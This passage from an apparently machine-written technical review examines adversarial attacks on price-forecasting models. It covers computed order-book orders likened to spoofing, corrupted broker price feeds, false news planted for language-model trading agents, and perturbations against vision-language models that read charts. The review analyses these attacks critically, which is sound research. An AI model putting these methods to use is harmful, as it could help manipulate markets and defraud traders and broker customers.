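Both images are drawn from the same price records, so an intruder who altered those records would change both at once, although not with the arbitrary pixel patterns that Ma's joint attack allows. Late fusion helps most when an attacker can alter only one of the images after the software has drawn it.

### Robustness without skill

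An MCC of −1 means that every prediction is wrong, so anyone who reversed the model's predictions would know the direction of the next day's price. That information comes from the attack, which uses the true outcome, because fifteen days of gold prices don't contain it.

Suppose an attacker has complete control over the answers of a forecaster with an MCC of 0.082, like ResNet-18 on indicators. The score after the attack depends on what the attacker knows and wants:

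| What the attacker does | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0.08 |
| Turns every forecast into "up" | about 50% | 0 |
| Reverses every forecast | 46% | −0.08 |
| Reverses only the correct forecasts | 0% | −1 |

The attacker has the same power over the model in the last three rows, but only the attack in the last row requires knowing tomorrow's price. Someone with that knowledge could put it to better use than attacking a forecasting model. An attacker without it can eliminate the model's predictive skill, but the model has very little.

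A low MCC under attack mainly shows that the attacker can control the forecasts, since even a network with no skill would score −1 if tiny changes could flip any of its forecasts. A model that forecast "up" every day would be perfectly robust but worthless. Researchers would do better to report skill on unaltered data separately from the share of forecasts an attacker can change.

The published scores imply that, at one grey level, Ma's attack reversed a net share of roughly 18% of the small network's correct forecasts from price charts and 25% of those from indicators. For ResNet-18, the shares were roughly 95% and 100%. The attack was meant to cause errors, so it did not test how easily forecasts that were already wrong could be reversed. They are probably about as vulnerable, since the outputs of a network with so little skill barely distinguish its right forecasts from its wrong ones.

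An attacker who can control a model's forecasts could still do harm even if the forecasts are worthless, because a trading program that acts on them still buys and sells, and the attacker may be able to choose when. The MCC doesn't measure this harm, which is separate from lost accuracy.

### Foundation models for time series

Ma trained the networks on 1,380 windows of a single price series. Many forecasters now start with a time-series foundation model instead. This is a large network, trained on many kinds of series, that can forecast a new series without further training.

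Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models on eight datasets. The datasets included electricity use, road traffic, births and retail sales, but no financial prices. They ran PGD on four of the models. The other two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert their inputs into discrete values, which blocks the gradient PGD needs. They also attacked all six with a black-box search that tries small changes and keeps those that increase the error.

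This is how much the forecast error grew, as a multiple of the error without an attack, averaged over the eight datasets:

| Model | White-box attack (PGD) | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.2 |
| Moirai | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| UniTS | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| TimeMoE | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.4 |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 1.4 |

The largest increases in error were all for TimesFM, whose error on solar power data rose to about 50 times its normal level. TimesFM was also among the most accurate models before the attack. PGD less than doubled the error of the other three models on average.

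TimeMoE's low figure under PGD understates the model's vulnerability, because the black-box search did more damage and an attacker with full knowledge of the model could run that search too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's design, which sends each input through only some of its parts, disrupts the gradient. If so, PGD failed because it relied on a poor gradient, and a better white-box attack might well succeed.

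Their perturbations are much larger than Ma's, although they describe them as minimal. The limit on the change to each value ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input series. If the series has a standard deviation of 1, the smallest limit is a quarter of a standard deviation. For a share whose price has a standard deviation of 1% within the window, that would be 0.25% of the price, about twelve times what Nehemya and colleagues needed to control three stock forecasters.

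The rule also depends on the units, because variance is a squared quantity. For a $100 share with a standard deviation of $1, the smallest limit is 25 cents if the prices are in dollars, but $25 if they are in cents. Rescaling every series first would avoid this.

Some of the more detailed findings probably carry over to prices. The forecasts depended most on the latest values in the input, like those of the chart forecaster described earlier. Longer inputs improved forecasts when there was no attack, but they also gave the attacker more values to change. When the attacker could change half the values, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 raised the error more than sevenfold.

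Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer forecasts towards a chosen path. The target closest to a trading scenario added a steady upward drift to the normal forecast. White-box attacks closed nearly 80% of the gap between the two for TimesFM and about 60% for Moirai, but under 15% for TimeMoE and UniTS. Attempts to change only a short stretch of the forecast were much less effective and often moved it further from the target.

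Like Gallagher and colleagues' program, these attacks change each overlapping window separately, so the same point in time can unrealistically have different values in different windows. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) prevents this by requiring one consistent change for each point in time. The attack still worked against leading forecasting models, so inconsistency between windows isn't the only reason such attacks succeed.

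Forecasting models can also fail without an attack. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 models on simulated faults, such as sudden shocks, gaps in the data and broken relations between series. They placed each fault where it was likely to affect the forecast most, but did not tailor it to the model being tested. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data became the worst under faults. Foundation models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile when a fault changed how the series behaved.

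That agrees with the results for TimesFM, but the test's design limits what the result means for markets. Zhao and colleagues corrupt only the input and score each forecast against the original future values, which makes sense for a broken sensor. A real market shock that changed how assets move together would also change the future values, so a model that reacted to it might be right.

Foundation models have the same problem as Ma's networks when forecasting financial returns. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) finds that newer versions of Moirai and TimesFM rank best overall, but that improvements over a random walk, which treats price changes as unpredictable, are "sparse and small". *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) is slightly more encouraging. One version of Chronos ranked stocks well enough to earn 20% a year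 in a simulated portfolio, although it forecast the returns themselves poorly. General training did not reliably produce such results across models and input lengths.

Kronos, a foundation model for candlestick data, may be the most relevant target. *Kronos* (2025) reports training it on over 12 billion price bars from more than 45 markets. No one seems to have published an adversarial test of the model.

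### Vision-language models and candlestick charts

People can now also show a chart to a general-purpose chatbot and ask where the price is going. These chatbots use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Researchers have tested such models on candlestick charts, but they have not measured adversarial weakness on price charts, where a model reads a chart adequately until someone computes a perturbation against it. Their tests cover two other failures that are easily mistaken for this one: misreading a clean chart, and being thrown off by random noise that nobody has fitted to the model.

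Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?*, gave seven commercial models clean images of a stock's daily and weekly charts and asked them to predict its return over the next 30 trading days. On Chinese stocks in 2023 and 2024, the models' accuracy in predicting the direction ranged from 49.4% (GPT-4o) to 53.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). XGBoost, a conventional method that received the numbers instead of pictures, reached 50.9%. The models' MCCs, calculated from the published counts, range from −0.02 to 0.07, no better than that of Ma's small network.

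Even these differences may mean little. Most models made 4,775 forecasts, covering 300 stocks on only about 16 dates. Because stocks tend to rise and fall together, the effective sample is much smaller than 4,775. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered for only about 11 of those dates.

The charts also showed the stock's code and the date, so a model could have memorized what happened next. Hu and colleagues compared two releases of GPT-4o, one from before a test period and one from after it, and found no clear sign of this.

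A model may read a chart correctly and still forecast poorly, because the chart may not contain the information needed to predict the price. Wang (2026), in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, therefore tested reading directly. Wang edited the prices and volumes behind a chart, redrew it, and checked whether the model's stated probability of a rise moved as it should under the textbook rule. For example, lowering the last close and shrinking the last volume bar turns a breakout, in which the price leaves its recent range, into a failed breakout, while the rest of the chart stays the same.

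None of the seven models did clearly better than chance. They scored between 0.43 and 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that Wang trained for the task scored 0.91, so the images contained the necessary information. The three open models gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86% to 96% of pairs. The four commercial models, which included GPT-5.3, changed their probability more often, but only 36% to 46% of those changes were in the right direction.

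The models followed the past trend. A trend stronger by one standard deviation raised the stated probability of a rise from 50% by about 5 to 10 percentage points, while the candlestick signal changed it by between −4 and +1 percentage points. Swapping red and green made no noticeable difference, so the models were not simply responding to colour.

Wang traces the commercial models' wrong-way answers largely to one common pattern, a failed breakout on low volume, in which the last price move is upwards but the rule predicts a fall. A model that answers "up" there breaks the rule, but Wang doesn't claim that the rule forecasts prices. The result is therefore evidence about whether models read charts as traders are taught to, and doesn't show whether they would lose money.

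The open models would look very robust in an attack study that counts changed answers. But the edits changed the pattern, so the models' answers should have changed more often than they did.

*VISTA* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2025) contains the only experiment covered here that adds noise to a stock chart. Models received 100 days of prices as text, together with a line chart, and were asked to predict the next five prices. The noise test scattered black and white specks over the chart and left the text unchanged. It used DePlot, a model with 282 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

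These are its mean squared errors on prices rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Stock | No noise | 2% noise | 4% noise | 6% noise | 7% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accor | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| Capgemini | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Air Liquide | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

For Air Liquide, the model's error nearly doubled at 5.5% noise, returned almost to normal at 6%, and nearly doubled again at 6.5%. This contradicts the claim by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues that the error rises steadily with the noise. They used only one random pattern of specks at each level, so much of the variation may be chance. Their conclusion that the model uses the picture is still plausible, since a model that ignored it would give the same answers at every noise level.

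This kind of noise is a poor guide to adversarial weakness. The specks are plainly visible and turn pixels fully black or white, yet the error for Capgemini rose by only about a tenth at the highest noise level. An adversarial perturbation can be far smaller and still cause errors because it changes every pixel in a direction that increases the model's error. Ma's study has no control using random noise of one grey level, which would show how much of the damage to ResNet-18 came from the choice of direction.

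Vision-language models are vulnerable to attack on other images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a perturbation that makes a model call a military tank an ambulance. The attacker needs full access only to the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers. Many systems use publicly available encoders, so an attacker could compute the perturbation on a free copy and use it against a commercial product with the same encoder.

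Nothing suggests that charts would be exempt from these losses, though ordinary image processing might weaken the perturbations. Hu and colleagues resized their charts and compressed them as JPEGs before sending them to the models, which would probably erase much of a one-level perturbation unless the attacker had accounted for these steps.

A test on charts would have to count the answers that change under perturbation, because models this close to chance have almost no accuracy to lose. It should also use newer models, since developers have already replaced all the commercial ones in both benchmarks.

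## Whether an attacker can reach the model's input

An attacker can change a price model's input either by placing orders on the exchange, which then appear in the market data everyone receives, or by altering the data on their way to the model. Each method has been tested in one main experiment. Goldblum and colleagues added orders to recorded Nasdaq order books, and Nehemya and colleagues altered the prices a broker sends to its customers.

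| | Orders on the exchange | Altered data feed |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A trading account and capital | Control of the broker, or of the victim's connection to it |
| What can change | Quantities on offer, and prices only through real trading | Any number in the feed |
| Whose input changes | Everyone who reads the order book | The broker's customers, or one victim |
| Effect on the real market | Others can react to the orders or trade against them | None until a fooled program trades |
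| Where the traces are | The exchange's records | Any other feed of the same prices |

### Orders added to recorded Nasdaq books

Goldblum and colleagues used the order books of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, with a snapshot every hundredth of a second during the first hour of trading. Their models forecast whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The input covers 60 seconds and has 6,000 numbers, one for each snapshot. Each number is the size-weighted average (SWA) of the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices, where sᵢ is the number of shares waiting at price pᵢ:

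SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Three models were trained on each stock: a linear classifier, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network of fully connected layers) and an LSTM. Without an attack, the models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The published standard error is about half a percentage point, based on 10,000 test windows. But those windows overlap heavily because they come from only four hours of trading per stock. Four hours contain 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes, which suggests a standard error of about 1.2 points. The best models probably beat chance, but the weakest may not.

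The attacker can add shares at any of the 20 prices but can't change the prices themselves. Adding n shares at price p to a book of S shares changes the average by:

ΔSWA = n(p − SWA) / (S + n)

An order therefore moves the average more when its price is further from it. Suppose the average is $9.005 and the prices are one cent apart. A hundred shares offered at the tenth-best sell price, $9.10, move the average 19 times as far as a hundred shares at the best one, $9.01. This probably helps explain why the added orders cluster at the edges of the book in the example that Goldblum and colleagues show. Most traders would pay the least attention to orders there, because they are the least likely to execute. The attack may therefore work partly because the model's input is unusual.

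A real order stays in the book after a trader places it, so the simulation carries each added order into every later snapshot that includes its price. It removes the order as soon as any trade occurs at that price, assuming the order has executed. This slightly disadvantages the attacker, because exchanges typically execute earlier orders at the same price first, and a late arrival would often stay in the book longer.

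The added sizes must be whole numbers because the order book records whole shares. The gradient may give 0.3 of a share at one moment and 2.6 at another, both of which the program has to round. Rounding hardly matters for a cheap stock with many shares on offer.

These are the results for Ford and Nvidia:

| Stock and model | Accuracy without attack | Change with random orders | Change with computed orders | Average value of computed orders |
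|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 points | −18.0 points | $26,808 |
| Ford, MLP | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 points | −14.6 points | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | +3.3 points | −5.2 points | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, MLP | 35.7% | −1.3 points | −8.1 points | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 points | −1.6 points | $5,327 |

With about $24,000 of orders computed to mislead it added to the order book, the MLP for Ford stock was right only 7% of the time. Random orders worth over $2 million lowered its accuracy by three percentage points. At about $9 a share, the computed orders came to roughly 2,700 shares, or 0.4% of the shares in the book. Results for General Electric were similar.

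The dollar figures are the total value of the orders, which the attacker must be able to pay for but doesn't necessarily lose. Few of the orders executed, and the price was about as likely to rise as to fall afterwards, so the average loss was under $1 before fees. The figures cover only successful attacks. The program could spend up to $100,000 on each window before giving up, so failed attacks presumably used more.

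The attack nearly failed on Nvidia because the attacker can only add whole shares. Nvidia cost about $180 a share at the time and had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume. A budget of $100,000 buys about 11,000 Ford shares but only about 550 Nvidia shares, and the attacker has 120,000 combinations of price and moment to choose from. Nvidia's order book is also thinner, so each added share moves its average further. The attacker therefore can't make the fine adjustments needed to follow the gradient. This protection comes from the share price and the depth of the book rather than the model, and a stock split would weaken it.

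The LSTMs' smaller losses probably don't mean the models are robust. Goldblum and colleagues suspect that the cause is gradient masking, the same kind of misleading gradient that may have protected TimeMoE from PGD, and their next experiment supports this.

### One set of orders prepared in advance

The attack on individual windows requires knowing the true outcome, data from the end of the window and the model's parameters, so the researchers who designed it don't consider it a real threat. Their universal attack needs none of this information. It is a single sequence of orders, computed on past data to push forecasts towards a chosen class. They added this sequence to later windows that they had not used to compute it. To test whether the attack transfers between models, they computed the orders on one model and used them against the others.

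The table shows how often this worked on Ford:

| Model under attack | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders amounted to 0.8% to 1.1% of the shares in the book. The LSTM was the easiest to fool with orders computed on another model, although it had lost the least accuracy to attacks computed from its own gradient.

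The rates count only windows that the model classified correctly and that did not already belong to the target class. This measure is strict but covers only a small part of the data. If the three classes are equally common and the LSTM is right 36% of the time in each, about 24% of all windows qualify. 40% of those is about 10% of all windows. The attack presumably also changed some forecasts that were already wrong, but the published rate excludes these.

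One universal attack fooled the model on 157 of 341 windows (46%) with orders worth 3.8% of the book. Adding a penalty on order size reduced the orders to 0.9% of the book, and the attack still fooled the model on 123 windows (36%).

The experiment doesn't test whether the attack still works when the orders are out of step with the victim's window. In the test, the sequence of orders starts and ends with the victim's 60-second window. But a trading program makes repeated forecasts as its window slides forward, and a forecast made five seconds later receives the same pattern shifted by 500 snapshots. Outsiders also don't know when a firm's model makes its forecasts, even if their attack transfers between models.

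The pattern of orders gives some reason for optimism about defending such models. To produce a forecast of a fall, the attack places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that the model predicts the size-weighted average will fall back after an artificial peak. This fits better than their other explanation, that the orders imitate downward momentum, because sell orders normally have prices above the average and so raise it. The forecast might come true, because cancelling the last sell orders would lower the average again. Nobody could profit directly from that fall, because nobody can trade at the average.

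### The likeness to spoofing

Traders have long misled each other by spoofing, which means placing orders they don't intend to execute. A spoofer who wants to sell at a better price places large buy orders to create an impression of demand, then cancels them after selling. Goldblum and colleagues regard such orders as crude, handmade adversarial perturbations. Their program produced a similar pattern, with orders far from the best price, although they hadn't designed it to imitate spoofers.

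Spoofing is illegal in the United States. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013) gives the statutory definition in its guidance on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010: "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". That provision is part of the law on commodities and futures. For shares such as Ford's, the authorities can use securities laws and the rules of the brokerage industry's regulator. The law firm King & Spalding lists all of these routes in *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* and says that each requires proof that the trader intended to cancel.

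The simulated attackers never cancel their orders, which stay in the book until a trade takes place at that price. Someone who did exactly this and accepted the resulting trades might not meet the definition of spoofing, though the broader bans on manipulation could still apply. A real attacker, however, would have good reason to cancel, since the orders could otherwise leave them with unwanted shares.

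Spoofing cases show that people do reach other traders' inputs in this way. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld a futures trader's criminal conviction for spoofing. The CFTC filed and settled 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them for $920 million (Byrd, 2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*). However, these cases don't show that anyone has computed small orders to fool a neural network. Spoofers usually rely on orders large enough for other traders to notice, whereas the simulated orders are too small to stand out.

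### The Norwegian day traders

In the closest documented case to an attack on a trading program, two Norwegian day traders used real orders. Working independently, they noticed how a US broker's program changed its buying and selling prices after each trade. According to the summary by the Supreme Court of Norway (2012), the prices moved in a pattern that did not depend on the volume traded, so a small trade could move them as far as a large one. The traders made series of trades, later reversed them, and usually made a profit.

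Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies the broker as Timber Hill and reports that both men received suspended prison sentences and fines in 2010. They won their appeal, the prosecutors appealed, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted them by three votes to two. The majority found that their conduct fit the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but acquitted them because they had traded openly, given no false information and used a method that the market seemed to accept. In the majority's view, they had reacted to a market inefficiency and had not, in effect, manipulated the market.

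The case weakens the earlier objection that outsiders can't see how a trading firm's model responds. A program that continuously offers to buy and sell shows part of its response in its prices. The two traders learned enough from those prices to make money, without gradients or knowledge of the code. But they found a simple flaw in a pricing rule, and a network that combines thousands of inputs would be much harder to work out by watching.

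### When other traders react

The main gap in the Nasdaq experiment is that it replays recorded orders, so other traders can't respond to the attacker's orders by withdrawing their own, trading against them, or following them. Any of these reactions would change the later part of the 60-second input, and the victim would receive a different input from the one the attacker computed. This could ruin the attack, or strengthen it if other programs were also fooled.

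Byrd built an artificial market in which traders do react. It has 500 traders who bid at random around a private estimate of the stock's value, 500 who trade when the price differs from their own estimate, and ten fast traders who read the order book to predict the next price move. Byrd added a spoofer and simulated 1,160 trading days with various settings. The spoofer made money and the fast traders lost money.

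The other 1,000 traders did slightly better when there was spoofing, presumably because the fast traders had been profiting at their expense. So fooling a group of programs doesn't necessarily hurt everyone else, though in a real market it might make prices less accurate.

Larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit, while smaller ones drew a weaker reaction and earned the spoofer less. This is some evidence against the idea that tiny orders can control trading programs. But Byrd's fast traders follow a fairly simple rule based on the balance of buy and sell orders, while a neural network may react strongly to a small pattern. Settling the question would require testing a neural forecaster in a market where others respond, which neither experiment does.

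Byrd's spoofer also had a large speed advantage. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fast traders' messages took 21 to 399 microseconds, at least 600 times as long. A slower spoofer would find it harder to cancel its orders in time.

In a further experiment, Byrd replaced the scripted spoofer with a program that learned by trial and error to maximise its profit, and it discovered spoofing on its own. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a generative model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as legitimate market making. As Byrd points out, the CFTC has said that merely reckless trading is not spoofing, so a firm whose program learned to spoof without anyone intending it might not be breaking the rule against spoofing.

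Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied real bitcoin and ether trading on the Coinbase exchange. They trained a small network on a million orders to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. They then varied the size and position of a hypothetical order to see how the prediction changed. It changed most for orders of $50,000 or more placed within a few hundredths of a per cent of the best price.

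A spoofer's order has little effect if it is far from the best price. Placing it closer increases its effect but also the chance that it executes, which would leave the spoofer with a large unwanted position. Fabre and Challet computed the expected profit for every order placed over four days in December (the paper gives the year as both 2022 and 2024). They found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. That figure may include honest orders, since honest traders also place large orders near the best price.

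Fabre and Challet may overestimate what a fake order can achieve. Their network learned from ordinary orders, and traders often place large buy orders because they have reason to expect a rise, so the price may rise for that reason and not because of the order. They also averaged over only ten moments for each combination of size and distance, and assumed that an order executes completely or not at all.

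If they are right that the effect fades with distance, the size-weighted average is a poor input, because it gives the most distant orders the most influence. A model that weighted orders by their actual effect on prices would probably resist the Nasdaq attack better. The evidence on distance is mixed, though. Fabre and Challet cite an earlier model in which the influence of orders did not decline steadily with distance, and in Byrd's market fake orders had the same effect three levels deep as eight levels deep.

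### A corrupted price feed

An attacker who alters the data instead of the market avoids these complications. Only the targets see the false prices, so the rest of the market doesn't react, and no order can execute by accident. Nehemya and colleagues consider three such attackers: a hacker who intercepts the data on their way to one trader, a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has taken over an honest broker's systems. The last two affect every customer who relies on the broker's data.

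The experiment used one-minute prices and volumes for S&P 500 stocks from September 2017 to February 2018. Three networks, including a convolutional one and an LSTM, received 25 minutes of data and predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were correct about two thirds of the time.

The researchers computed a single perturbation for each stock and network from 120 windows in early January 2018, to make the network forecast a rise whatever the price was doing. They added it, unchanged, to windows from the next six weeks. For the five stocks in the main test, the networks forecast a rise in over 92% of the altered windows on average. The attack worked best in the first weeks and worst in the fifth, when the market fell sharply several times.

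The published perturbation, 0.02% of the share price, is the average change in the closing price. The dollar amounts in the results work out to slightly more, between 0.024% and 0.028%, or about 27 cents on a $1,100 stock.

Such small changes can work because the networks' inputs include returns over short periods. The software groups the 25 minutes into five blocks and computes, among other things, the return from one block's average price to the next. Raising every price by 0.02% would leave these returns unchanged, but raising prices by 0.02% in one block and lowering them by 0.02% in the next shifts the return between the two by 0.04 percentage points. A stock that typically moves 1% in a day typically moves about 0.11% in five minutes, so this shift is over a third of a typical five-minute return.

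### What a fooling rate of 91% means

The main results are targeted fooling rates, the share of altered windows in which the network forecasts a rise. At a rate of 91%, the attack changed far fewer than 91% of the forecasts, because the network already forecast a rise in about half of the windows before the attack.

Each weekly test set contained 100 windows followed by a rise and 100 followed by a fall. A network that makes both kinds of error equally often will forecast a rise in 50% of them without any attack. Nehemya and colleagues also report an untargeted rate, which, as explained earlier, most likely counts changed forecasts. Subtracting it from the targeted rate gives almost exactly 50% for all three groups of stocks:

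| Average share price | Forecasts of a rise under attack | Forecasts changed by the attack | Difference | Forecasts changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | 91.35% | 41.41% | 49.94% | 15.64% |
| $545 | 89.55% | 39.58% | 49.97% | 15.96% |
| $141 | 93.93% | 43.93% | 50.00% | 18.08% |

For the most expensive stocks, the attack still gave a high degree of control, turning about 41 of every 50 forecasts of a fall into forecasts of a rise and leaving the rest unchanged. Random noise of the same size changed 16% of forecasts, and by that fair baseline the computed perturbation was about 2.6 times as effective. The noise changed forecasts in both directions, so it moved the share of "rise" forecasts by no more than two percentage points.

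If random noise of 0.02% in the price, no larger than a routine data error, changes about one forecast in six, the networks are unstable even when no one attacks them.

Some of the reversals correct wrong forecasts, so accuracy falls less than either rate suggests. If the attack reversed right and wrong forecasts equally often, accuracy would drop from 67% to about 53%. The attacker makes the network forecast a rise nearly every time, which is right about half the time in a balanced test.

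### How far the result extends

The perturbations also transferred between networks. On IBM and Apple stock, a perturbation computed for one network made the other two forecast a rise in 93% to 95% of windows, up from about 50%. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to shared preprocessing code. All three networks received the same 17 features from that code, so a perturbation that distorts those features reaches every network, regardless of the network's design. The result is weak evidence about transfer to firms that prepare their data differently.

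The test also has the problem of overlapping windows described earlier. The perturbation assigns a different change to each position in the 25-minute window, but a broker that sends each price only once can apply only one of these changes to it. The attack fits a program that downloads the whole 25 minutes again for each forecast, or one that forecasts only every 25 minutes. Otherwise, the attacker would need a suitably repeating perturbation, which would probably be weaker.

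Access is the larger obstacle, because the attacker must break into a broker or a data connection, which is difficult and a serious crime. Someone with that much control could also try something simpler, such as trading from customers' accounts, as hackers have done before. Nehemya and colleagues reply that those crimes are conspicuous, while a change of 0.02% looks like a routine error. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for months, but that attacker still needs a way to profit from the forecasts.

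A corrupted broker would mainly affect smaller traders, because the fastest firms generally take their data directly from the exchange. A trader can check for corrupted data by comparing feeds from several brokers, though this has costs.

### Attacks under real-time limits

Both teams used perturbations computed in advance because live markets leave little time for computation. In high-frequency trading, successive events in the order book can be nanoseconds or microseconds apart, according to *FINN-GL* (2025), a study of fast hardware for neural networks. The Nasdaq attack on individual windows takes up to 200 gradient steps, so the order book would change before the attack finished. The defender's model also has to keep up with the market, but *FINN-GL* observes that most papers on order-book forecasting don't report how long their models take. It is therefore often unclear whether the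 models under attack could trade at these speeds.

Nehemya and colleagues argue that the order-book attack can only work on thinly traded stocks, because a busy book may change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. In the Nasdaq experiment, however, the attack succeeded on Ford and General Electric and almost failed on the less heavily traded Nvidia. These results don't contradict the argument, because the simulated orders arrive without delay, so the experiment tests the effect of rounding but not of lateness. In a real market, both could limit the attack, which would leave few suitable stocks.

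*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent work on timing. Its attacker sees only a limited stretch of recent data, must act before later data arrive, and alters fewer than 10% of time steps. The attacker knows the model's parameters, and the data are household electricity readings, not prices. The attack chooses which time steps to alter using the model's prediction interval, the range it predicts for the next value. It produced forecast errors up to 2.42 times as large as those from an earlier method that attacks at a similar rate without choosing when to attack.

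The advantage shrinks as the perturbation budget grows, and in one test at the largest budget it was only 8%. The attack strikes when the interval is widest, which normally means that the model is least certain, although the researchers say it strikes when the model is most confident. Forecasts at such moments tend to be poor anyway. Because the comparison doesn't subtract the error that would have occurred at the same moments without an attack, some of the apparent damage may come from choosing difficult moments.

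Selective attacks would still matter for trading. A program that trades only a few times a day is exposed only when it is about to act, and an attacker who knew those moments could leave the data alone for the rest of the day. Altering fewer prices would also leave less to detect. In the electricity tests, a standard detector did worse against the selective attack than against the earlier one. Zeng and colleagues list robustness to changing conditions in real time among the open questions in research on financial attacks.

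Systems built on large language models may be easier to reach because they read more kinds of data. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examines 15 research prototypes for trading with language models, 13 of which combine at least three types of input, such as prices and news. It warns that such systems often don't check where their data come from. An attacker could then choose the least protected source, and could plant a false news item without gaining access to a broker's systems or placing $24,000 of orders. But a firm that trades real money may check its sources more carefully than these prototypes do.

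## Whether defences work, and what they cost in accuracy

Researchers have tried to protect price models by training them on perturbed data, by filtering out suspicious inputs, and by adding random noise in a way that gives a mathematical guarantee. Training on perturbed data sometimes improves forecasts of unaltered prices, but this doesn't show that a model resists attacks. When researchers did measure resistance, they often used weaker attacks than a determined attacker would.

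### Training on the worst case

In its strict form, adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget and then adjusts the network to cope with it. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, give the standard formula, a minimisation over a maximisation:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

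The maximisation is an attack, usually PGD, and the minimisation is ordinary training. The program has to repeat the attack throughout training, because each adjustment to the network changes which perturbation is worst.

Data augmentation needs less computation. It adds mildly perturbed copies to the training data once, before ordinary training, but it can miss the perturbations that change a forecast. For example, the earlier linear model, with weights −2, 1 and 3, gave a score of 0.1 and so forecast "up". If a program moves each of the three inputs up or down by 0.02 at random, there are eight possible results. Only one changes the forecast, and strict adversarial training would use that one every time.

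The gap between worst-case and random perturbations widens with the number of inputs. In a linear model with n weights of equal size, the worst perturbation shifts the score √n times as far as a typical random one. That is about 3 times for the ten diagonal entries of a GAF matrix and 62 times for a 64-by-60 chart. Random perturbations therefore approximate the worst case much better in the candlestick experiments than in experiments on chart images.

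Training on perturbed data doesn't always reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues write that Szegedy's group made a network more stable this way but less accurate, while Goodfellow's group improved both stability and accuracy on handwritten digits. A later team, using the strict method, improved both on small photographs.

### The June 2020 candlestick study

Chen and colleagues hoped for the same double benefit with candlestick patterns. They trained a GAF network on 1,500 windows of euro-dollar minute bars for each of eight patterns. They then altered the windows with the random search described earlier, which scales the diagonal by 0.99 to 1.01. They kept the altered windows that the network still classified correctly and mixed them in equal parts with the originals.

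This is closer to data augmentation than to worst-case training, because the method discards every window that the network misclassifies. It does so to avoid keeping windows that have lost their pattern. In the linear example, it would discard the only one of the eight results that the model gets wrong.

They trained 100 networks on the original windows and 100 on the mixture. Mean accuracy was 90.72% for the first group and 90.85% for the second, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.37 percentage points. A paired t-test gave p = 0.013, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the difference is only 0.13 points, which would be about four windows on a test set as large as Chen and Tsai's 3,150.

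The test also doesn't show that the perturbations caused the gain. If the mixture contained all the original windows plus an equal number of altered ones, each pass through the data was twice as long, so the gain may have come from longer training. A third group of networks, trained on duplicated windows or windows with random noise, would have settled this.

To measure stability, the researchers took the most accurate network from each group (91.74% and 91.78%) and attacked it. These are the successful attacks out of 1,500 for each label:

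| Label | Trained on original windows | Trained on the mixture | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 (33.67%) | 482 (32.13%) | −1.5 |
| 2 | 952 (63.47%) | 918 (61.20%) | −2.3 |
| 3 | 1,238 (82.53%) | 1,163 (77.53%) | −5.0 |
| 4 | 1,408 (93.87%) | 1,420 (94.67%) | +0.8 |
| 5 | 715 (47.67%) | 392 (26.13%) | −21.5 |
| 6 | 1,047 (69.80%) | 894 (59.60%) | −10.2 |
| 7 | 1,265 (84.33%) | 965 (64.33%) | −20.0 |
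| 8 | 1,375 (91.67%) | 1,283 (85.53%) | −6.1 |
| Mean | 70.88% | 62.64% | −8.2 |

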